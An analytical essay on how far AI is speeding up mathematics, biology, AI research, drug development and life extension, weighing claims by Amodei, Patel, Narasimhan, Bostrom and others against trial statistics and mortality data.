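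One of the 372 was matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps. Between 1969 and 2025, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.3713. Google DeepMind reduced it to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI's October paper reduced it to 2.25. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, a standard model of such calculations. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author, writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had planned to assume 2.25 was optimal if about a month passed without an improvement, and that it had not occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

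Anthropic's latest result, from December 2, settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors, as a rotation does. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every linear operator maps some smaller part of the space into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether the same is true of every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics. An internal model showed that it is not by building a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The five-page paper names Claude as its author. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while thousands of mathematicians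 have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) in Quanta Magazine.

Some mathematicians complain that OpenAI's October papers are badly written. Fortnow replies in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that human proofs are often messy too. As a student, he spent many hours checking every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad, but when his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, "I had nothing", he writes. Similarly, a reader of a proof checked in Lean can be certain that it works but gets no explanation of why. People such as O'Donnell are now explaining the proofs, sometimes with AI's help, and this seems likely to take much longer than producing them did.

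### Proteins and a new enzyme system

AlphaFold remains the best example of AI's usefulness in biology. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues trained it on the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. Experimenters had worked these out over decades, and having them available let the system learn quickly. The team tested it in a blind contest, on proteins whose shapes the organisers knew from new experiments but the contestants did not. In most cases, its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended the method to predict how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs.

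The best-known biological result of 2026 could not be checked against a known answer. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person working full time. It is close to the kind of search that would have helped with CRISPR itself. In early October nobody knew what the new system does, much as biologists did not know what CRISPR did in 2002. Finding out takes laboratory work.

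Credit for this result is also disputed. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the result is weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising question in biology, though still good evidence that it can search a very large database quickly. Anthropic stood to gain from the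 more impressive account because its stock market debut was two months away.

### AI research by AI agents

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

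EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the success rates for coding agents that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

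Doubling agents' success rate on single tasks can raise their success rate on projects made up of several tasks by much more. Agents would complete a project of three consecutive tasks unaided 1% of the time at March's rate (0.23³) and still only 10% of the time at October's (0.46³), assuming that success at one task does not affect the chance of success at the next.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't measure improvement in the models alone. The rates overstate that improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understate it if they began giving agents more ambitious tasks. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the second answer implies that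 agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6), but this estimate rests on employees' opinions about a hypothetical trade involving their own company's product.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar estimate from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Doubling the pace of research within a year is a large effect, but it is well short of a tenfold increase, even though nearly all work in the field happens on a computer.

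### Whether mathematics is a preview

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast about AI, and his audience depends partly on interest in the subject. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast largely because of progress in mathematics, where models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium problem three years later.

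In an essay that Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees but points out that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. He adds that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians often solve conjectures in order to understand something, whereas AI companies accept any method that improves a model, even if nobody knows why it works. Patel therefore thinks that persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields would be enough for rapid progress. He mentions an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

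In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind. When they and their collaborators had leading agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The essay also announces their new research organisation, which will study the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects, so they have a professional stake in those obstacles being important.

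The two sides disagree less about today's AI than this suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium problems can't do his video editor's job. They disagree about whether AI research is more like proving theorems or editing video. Cindy Wu, a critic, argues that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't raise without meeting the goal. Patel replies that AI research already has good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and that methods developed for one task often work on others, as the transformer did after it was developed for translation.

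Patel's reply works better for AI research than for science in general. Predicting unseen text is a real measure of progress, and it can be tested on a computer, without a laboratory. But the rejected papers count against him, because they come from the field where his argument depends on AI doing well. The test was published in July, before OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer systems. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that will be much better evidence for Patel's view than AI proving another famous theorem.

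Experimental science also lacks the cheap checking that helps AI in mathematics. Suppose one in ten of an AI's ideas is right. In mathematics, Lean can reject the other nine for little more than the cost of computing. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a year will confirm only two ideas in that time, even if the AI supplies a million. If the AI gets better at choosing, so that half of the ideas it sends to the laboratory are right, the laboratory will confirm ten. That gain depends on judging ideas well before they are tested, and most of this year's proofs provide little evidence of whether AI can do that.

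AlphaFold is a partial exception, because decades of experiments had made it possible to check predictions immediately. Other parts of biology could follow if someone first collects the data, and AI could help design the experiments. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about obstacles in medicine. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacles, and they cite Amodei's compressed century as an example, which is a little unfair given how much he writes about limits. They also criticise people who point to slow clinical trials without asking whether trials could be faster.

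## From a discovery to an approved treatment

The fourth premise of the optimistic case is that discoveries become effective treatments that regulators approve. Few do today. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from an idea about a disease to a pharmacy, and more than nine in ten candidates that reach human trials fail. If AI improves this process only a little, a tenfold rise in discoveries could still lead to just a modest rise in treatments.

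### The steps of drug development

Development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, test versions of it in cells, and improve the best ones until they have a candidate worth giving to people. They also test it in animals, mainly to see whether it is poisonous. All this normally takes about four years, according to *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article about the drug maker Novartis.

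Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that doctors can check its safety and see how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually without the patients or their doctors knowing who is getting which treatment. The company then sends its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow sales.

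*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs, reports that the clinical stage takes a median of 8.3 years and that about 7.9% of candidates entering phase 1 win approval. It gives two estimates of the cost of developing an approved drug, an older one of $2.6 billion and a newer one of about $879 million. Such estimates vary with the drugs in the sample and how researchers count failures and the cost of tying up money for years.

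The 7.9% is the product of several steps. The trade group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020 about 52% of candidates passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, and 58% of the rest passed phase 3. Regulators approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

At that rate a company needs 12 or 13 candidates in trials for each approval, so one success has to pay for 11 or 12 failures. Cancer drugs fail more often. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases combined and a less than 5% chance of passing all three.

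### Why most candidates fail

Phase 2 trials eliminate the largest share of drug candidates, often for reasons that have little to do with the chemistry. A drug can be safe and block its target as intended without helping patients, because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought or because the body compensates. Animal tests often don't reveal this, since a mouse with an artificially induced disease is a poor guide to a person whose disease developed over decades.

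Drugs often fail in phase 3 because their effect is too small. Companies choose drugs that did well in phase 2, and some of those drugs did well partly by luck. A larger trial then gives an estimate closer to the true effect, which may be too weak to justify the side effects.

Better tools have not prevented these failures in the past. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Over the same period, sequencing DNA became billions of times cheaper and chemists learned to make and screen compounds far faster. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but nobody has come close to reversing it.

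Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations. New drugs have to improve on old ones that are still good and now cheap, regulators have become more cautious, and companies spent freely while profits were high. They also suspected that the industry had relied too much on screening huge numbers of compounds against single targets. In a later paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts what happens in patients can be worth more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. If they are right, an AI that produces many more candidates would help much less than one that is somewhat better at predicting which ones will work.

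### Rentosertib

The most closely watched test of an AI-designed drug involves rentosertib, a potential treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a drug company listed in Hong Kong, used two AI systems to develop rentosertib. One ranked possible targets by combining data from scarred tissue with the scientific literature, and the other designed a molecule to act on the chosen target, a protein called TNIK.

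*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine went from target to candidate in roughly 18 months, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to get from target to candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. These are the company's own figures, and it sells its AI software to other drug makers, but a saving of a year or two seems plausible.

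The phase 2a trial involved 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, all for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

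The difference of about 119 ml is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. But the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals, treating the groups as independent, puts the difference between about −10 and 250 ml, which just includes no effect. This was also the best result from three doses, and selecting the best of three tends to overstate a drug's effect. Measures of the patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

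Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. That difference could be due to chance, as could the improvement in breathing, but the possible harm should be taken as seriously as the possible benefit. Patients most often stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

A phase 3 trial should settle much of this. According to Respiratory Therapy, it is due to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks, and its main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines per year. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose, so even that patient will not finish before September 2027. That dose came fifteen months after the phase 2a results were published, nearly as long as the company had taken to get from a target to a drug candidate.

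Another drug for the same disease shows how hard such trials are to predict. In October 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb announced results from a phase 3 trial of admilparant in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity over a year, but the higher dose's effect was not statistically significant. The company had not yet published the size of either effect.

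### The record of AI-designed drugs

The best-known evidence on AI-designed drugs as a group comes from an analysis by Boston Consulting Group. ProMarket reports that the analysis covered about two dozen molecules that had reached trials, and that 80 to 90% of them succeeded in phase 1, compared with about half historically. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which the analysis treats as ordinary for the industry. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule itself, while phase 2 also tests the theory of the disease behind it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the results to mean that AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but does not yet reduce the risk that the target is wrong.

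The investment data firm PitchBook reads the 40% more favourably, comparing it with a current industry average of 29%. But BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes that the data include only ten completed trials. If the true chance of success were 29%, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. The phase 2 record is therefore compatible with AI having either no advantage or a large one.

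The phase 1 result is less likely to be luck, though AI may not explain all of it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common anyway. A fair comparison would match AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs against equally familiar targets. IQVIA (2026) makes the comparison somewhat fairer by comparing small companies with others of the same size, and finds a phase 1 success rate of 75% for programmes that use AI. IQVIA runs trials and sells data services to drug makers, so it benefits from interest in such methods. It also reports that development times across the industry have risen to match their longest in a decade.

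If AI raised phase 1 success from 52% to 80% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would be 0.80 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91, or about 12%. If phase 2 success also rose to 40%, the overall rate would be about 17%. Either improvement would be valuable, but more than four in five candidates would still fail. These figures assume that the extra drugs passing phase 1 are as likely to work as the rest.

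Several AI companies have already had failures. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals' drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy in studies, and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that this type of drug did little. BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug did not work.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese drug maker Takeda, has the best phase 3 result so far. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those taking Sotyktu, an existing pill that acts on the same target. The FDA has given the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

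Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold it to Takeda, developed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning. It is a much better molecule for a target already known to be good, which fits the phase 1 evidence about where computers help most. Rentosertib is a harder test, because AI chose the target as well.

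### The dispute of November 2026

Anthropic began marketing its shares on November 10, 2026 with a video for investors. In it, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible, as Constantin reports in *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (2026). Several doctors and a biotech executive also objected.

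This forecast was stronger than the one in Amodei's 2024 essay, which counts the years only from the arrival of powerful AI. It was also stronger than the cofounders' letter to the same investors, which described AI as "potentially curing" such diseases and put cures "within reach". Amodei and his cofounders were about to sell shares, so they had an unusually direct reason to sound confident that month. Lauterbach is a politician and has something to gain from a public quarrel with a famous executive, but he has far less at stake.

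The more informative disagreement came from Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. He told the Financial Times in an interview published on November 23 that AI would probably not cure cancer in five to ten years. He estimates that researchers understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. They understand a much larger share of language and computer code, so AI models can learn and predict those far better. The 5% is an impression rather than a measurement, since nobody has a list of everything there is to know about the body.

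Narasimhan thinks AI can save up to two of the four years before human trials and, within a decade, cut average development time from 12 years to eight. He also hopes that the share of candidates that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. Better phase 1 results alone would achieve that, so it doesn't require AI to get better at choosing targets. His hopes for speed are more demanding, because even if early research takes two years less, trials and approval would also have to take two years less.

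*诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (赵, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that Narasimhan expects the truth to lie between the AI companies' hopes and the drug industry's scepticism. As a director of Anthropic, he has reason to want people to believe in its technology, but he also heads Novartis, whose skill at running large trials would be worth less if AI made them unnecessary.

Suppose that 1,000 candidates enter human trials each year. At 8% success, 80 eventually win approval, which is close to the 79 new medicines that IQVIA counted worldwide in its latest report. If AI raised the success rate to 12%, 120 would win approval, or 1.5 times as many. Even at that higher rate, a tenfold rise to 800 approvals a year would require about 6,700 candidates to enter trials each year, 6.7 times as many as before, along with the patients, doctors and money to test them.

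If the same number of candidates enter trials each year and the same share succeed, shorter development brings approvals sooner and temporarily raises the yearly number, which then returns to what it was. Shorter development also frees up capacity, because each candidate spends less time in trials. If trials and approval take six years instead of eight, the 6,700 candidates a year mean about five times as many in trials at any one moment (6.7 × 6/8), rather than 6.7 times.

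Speed matters more for Amodei's deadline. A drug approved in late 2036 after 12 years of development must have started in late 2024. If development takes eight years, the drug can start as late as 2028, but Narasimhan expects that pace to be typical only at the end of the decade. Most of the drugs that patients receive before Amodei's deadline will therefore act on targets that researchers already know or will find in the next two years or so. For Amodei's forecast to come true, either those drugs have to be far better than past ones, or development has to become much faster than Narasimhan expects.

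Amodei could fairly reply that the number of approvals is a poor measure of progress. Many new drugs improve only slightly on old ones, while a single excellent drug can nearly eliminate a disease. The hepatitis C pills introduced in the 2010s cure more than nine in ten patients. A few dozen drugs that good, aimed at the right diseases, would do more good than 800 ordinary ones. But hepatitis C is caused by a virus, so drugs can target parts of it that the patient's own cells don't have. Cancer and Alzheimer's arise from the body's own cells and proteins, so there is less reason to expect drugs to work as well against them.

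On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei complained that a good idea can take decades to become a treatment. Anthropic is now buying small biotech companies and building its own laboratories. Isomorphic Labs, which works with Novartis, raised $5 billion the same month. Both companies are spending as if laboratory work will remain necessary for some time.

### Whether trials could be much faster

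Amodei's strongest argument for faster trials is that better drugs are easier to test. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it is looking for, if patients vary as much as before:

patients needed ∝ 1 / (size of effect)²

Testing a drug with three times the effect takes about a ninth as many patients. A trial like admilparant's, which has 1,255 patients, could then be run with about 140. Large effects sometimes also appear sooner. If a drug restored scarred lungs, doctors would notice in less than a year. But a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy people takes years to test however well it works, because the people on placebo have to start getting ill before anyone can see a difference.

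Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. A trial has to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators could approve a very effective drug earlier and look for rare harms once patients are using it. This is probably a good trade for someone with pulmonary fibrosis, who may have three years to live, but it is a worse one for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

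People usually cite the COVID vaccines to show that development can be fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that December, after a trial of about 43,000 people. Of the 170 participants who caught COVID in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and eight had received the vaccine. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments bought doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and regulators gave the results priority. Governments could repeat all of this for other diseases.

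Other advantages would be harder to repeat. Earlier work on related viruses had identified the right target, the spike protein. The vaccine's effect was very large, and so many people were catching the virus that the trial produced a result within months. Cancer trials rarely have any of these advantages. The vaccines are good evidence that money and urgency can remove years of administrative delay, but only weak evidence that they can shorten the time a disease takes to progress or respond to treatment.

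Simulation could in principle make drug testing faster and reduce the number of patients it requires. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that regulators decide now the conditions under which they would accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity, best dose and behaviour in the body. He also suggests "synthetic control arms", in which data on similar patients replace some of the people who would otherwise take a placebo. He says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in the US or Europe, and attributes part of that time to the assumption that most candidates don't work.

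That assumption still holds, including for AI-designed drugs. Predicting toxicity or dose seems the most promising of these uses, because it resembles what AI already does well in phase 1. Predicting whether a new target will help patients is much harder. AlphaFold learned from a large store of known protein structures, but very few completed trials show how people respond to drugs with entirely new targets, and getting more such data would mainly require running more trials. Synthetic controls have a different weakness. Patients in old records may have been healthier or sicker than those who volunteer for a new trial, and only random assignment reliably removes such differences.

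Amodei also wants more use of surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the result patients care about. Lung capacity, for example, already stands in for survival in pulmonary fibrosis. A good surrogate for ageing or Alzheimer's could save years of testing, but relying on a misleading one can lead to deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. A large trial later found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they did suppress the irregular beats.

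AI could help find better surrogates by searching large sets of patient records, but researchers would still have to check them against what eventually happens to patients. For a slow disease, the first check takes years unless suitable old data exist. A surrogate that passes could help test every later drug for the disease, so Amodei has a good case for starting early.

Amodei and Narasimhan disagree less about reform than the November headlines suggest. Narasimhan insists that drugs will still need testing in animals and then in people, but he accepts that regulators might relax their requirements if researchers could show that they predict a drug's behaviour reliably. Amodei wants agencies to write the standards in advance, so that they can adopt new methods as soon as the methods work. Writing them early would do little harm if AI's predictions turn out to be poor. The best sign that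 the predictions are good would be a clear rise in the phase 2 success rate, but ten trials, four of them successful, are far too few to show one.

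## Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Faster trials would bring treatments sooner, but what it means to "end disease" depends on what the treatments do. A cure removes a disease from someone who has it, so that treatment can stop. Prevention stops people from getting it. Managing a disease means keeping patients alive, and ideally well, while they still have it, as HIV drugs do. Eradication means permanently reducing cases to zero worldwide, so that nobody needs protection. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

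Amodei hopes that disease will one day sound to today's children the way scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague sounds to adults now. Of the three, only smallpox has been eradicated. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but people with very poor diets still get it. Plague still circulates among wild rodents, though antibiotics usually cure it if given early. Cancer and Alzheimer's arise anew in each person, so they could at best be controlled, like scurvy or plague, and every generation would need the treatment.

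If doctors learned to manage every disease but cure none, fewer people would die of disease but more would have one. Suppose 1,000 people a year get a disease that kills them after five years on average, so about 5,000 people have it at any time. A drug that keeps them alive for 30 years would raise that number to about 30,000. The patients would be much better off, but few people would call this the end of disease.

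### Competing causes of death

A person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia, which demographers call competing causes of death. To estimate how much a cure would add to life expectancy, they take a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age, and recalculate it without the deaths from that disease. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, did this for Germany and found that ending cancer completely would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth and an average of 2.66 years for people already alive. Gandjour also cites estimates of about four years for the Netherlands and two to three for the United States.

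A rough calculation shows why the gain is so small. Suppose cancer causes one death in five and kills people at 72 on average, which is about right for the United States. The average American aged 72 has 14.6 years left, according to Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*. A fifth of people would gain those years and the rest would gain nothing:

0.2 × 14.6 ≈ 2.9 years

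The patients themselves would gain a great deal, including freedom from the illness and its treatment, which life expectancy doesn't measure.

*The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy* explains that these estimates assume causes of death are independent. In practice, they are often linked. A smoker who avoids lung cancer still has an unusually high risk of heart disease, so the true gain from ending cancer is probably a little smaller than estimated.

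### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the mortality hazard, the probability that a person alive at the start of a year dies within it, rises exponentially with adult age. It doubles about every eight years, according to Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*:

hazard at age x + 8 ≈ 2 × hazard at age x

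The American figures for 2024 fit this well from middle age onwards. The hazard rises 35-fold in 40 years, from 0.39% at 50 to 13.8% at 90, doubling every 7.8 years. The law works less well for young adults, who die mostly from accidents, violence and overdoses. Death rates from most individual diseases also rise exponentially over a wide range of ages, according to *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*, so a person who escapes one disease soon faces a high risk from the others.

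The law also gives an estimate of what medicine could achieve without slowing ageing. Halving the risk of death at every age gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger, which adds about eight years of life. Preventing 90% of deaths at every age adds about 27 years (8 × log₂ 10). Raising American life expectancy from 79 to the 150 that Amodei suggests would mean dividing the risk by 2^(71/8), or about 470. Doctors would have to prevent 99.8% of deaths at every age, in bodies that kept deteriorating as they do now. Slowing or reversing ageing looks much more feasible, and it would reduce many diseases at once.

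Some researchers think the yearly risk of dying stops rising after about age 105, but Gavrilov and Gavrilova dispute this. They checked 930 records of Americans who had supposedly reached 106 or more, and the plateau disappeared when they left out people whose age they could not confirm. Even if the plateau is real, it would hardly help anyone, because about half of the people who reach it die each year.

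### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes a far larger gain in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he weighs AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. He supposes that rejuvenation medicine permanently gives everyone the annual risk of death of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%.

Call the constant hazard h and the average number of years left L, counting the year of death as a full year. Everyone gets this year, and the share who survive it, 1 − h, then have L years left again, because their hazard hasn't changed:

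L = 1 + (1 − h) × L

Solving this gives L = 1/h, so the average is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Half of people would die within about 990 years, and one in 20 would live for more than 4,000.

The figure is for a treatment that reaches everyone, works indefinitely and makes old people young again. Stopping ageing would do much less for people who are already old. The table shows the results of applying the same formula to the hazards that Arias and colleagues report.

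| Age at which ageing stops | Yearly hazard | Average years left today | Average years left if the hazard stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 59.7 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 0.39% | 32.0 | 257 |
| 70 | 1.81% | 16.0 | 55 |
| 80 | 4.62% | 9.4 | 22 |
| 90 | 13.80% | 4.6 | 7 |

Slowing ageing would have even less effect. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years instead of every eight from the age of 50, the average 50-year-old would live to about 100 instead of 82.

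Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But the figure assumes that the next thousand years will be as safe as a rich country is today. An additional one-in-1,000 chance each year of dying in a war or other disaster would reduce the average to about 590 years (1/0.0017). When the yearly risk of death is this low, small changes in it have a large effect on the average. The risk for American women aged 20 gives about 2,600 years, while the risk for men the same age gives about 970.

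### Longer lives in animals

Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*. The gains in mice are smaller. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system after transplants, extended the lives of male mice by 9% and female mice by 14%, measured by the age at which 90% had died. The mice were already 600 days old when treatment began, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. In later studies, higher doses increased median lifespan by about a quarter.

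These experiments are good evidence that a drug can postpone death even when treatment starts late. They are weaker evidence about ageing itself, because laboratory mice often die of cancer and rapamycin slows the growth of tumours. The results may also not apply to longer-lived animals. Eating much less food reliably prolongs the lives of many mice, but only one of two long studies in monkeys found that it lengthened life.

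Partial reprogramming is a more ambitious approach. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell can no longer do its job, so researchers now try to stop the process partway, usually with only three of the genes.

Researchers at Rejuvenate Bio, a company that develops such treatments, gave very old mice the three genes and reported that median remaining lifespan rose by 109%. But the control mice had only about nine weeks left, so the gain was about ten weeks, or 7% of total lifespan.

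### The first human trial of reprogramming

Life Biosciences, a company that the Harvard biologist David Sinclair co-founded, is running the first human trial of partial reprogramming. In April 2026, an eye doctor in California injected the treatment, ER-100, into the left eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, whose cells do not normally grow back in adults.

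A virus carries the three genes into these cells, and the genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can turn the treatment off if something goes wrong (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). The main fear is that some cells will become cancerous. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity medicine company, told Ledford that the potential for "catastrophic side effects is high". He added that the eye is a sensible place to start because problems there are less likely to kill the patient.

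The company plans to treat up to 12 people. According to *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026), it had treated three by October and reported that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the patients had early signs of better vision. A few months of data from three patients can't rule out cancer. The improvements are encouraging, but vision tests vary from day to day, and the company and Sinclair have a financial interest in reporting progress.

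Even complete success would not show that reprogramming lengthens life. Rejuvenating one organ has the same limitation as curing one disease, because the rest of the body keeps ageing. Life Biosciences' chief scientist told Ledford that the company is not currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can slow ageing throughout so complex a body without serious side effects.

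### Demographers' doubts about very long lives

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's argument that a life expectancy of 150 is "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. Much of that rise came from saving babies and children, who had most of their lives ahead of them. Rich countries can't repeat that gain. Even if no American died before 65, life expectancy would rise only from 79.0 to 84.7.

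The demographer S. Jay Olshansky predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues reported that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. According to *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (Farrelly, 2024), they concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless ageing is markedly slowed, and that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. At 2024 death rates, 3% of American women and 1.2% of American men would reach that age.

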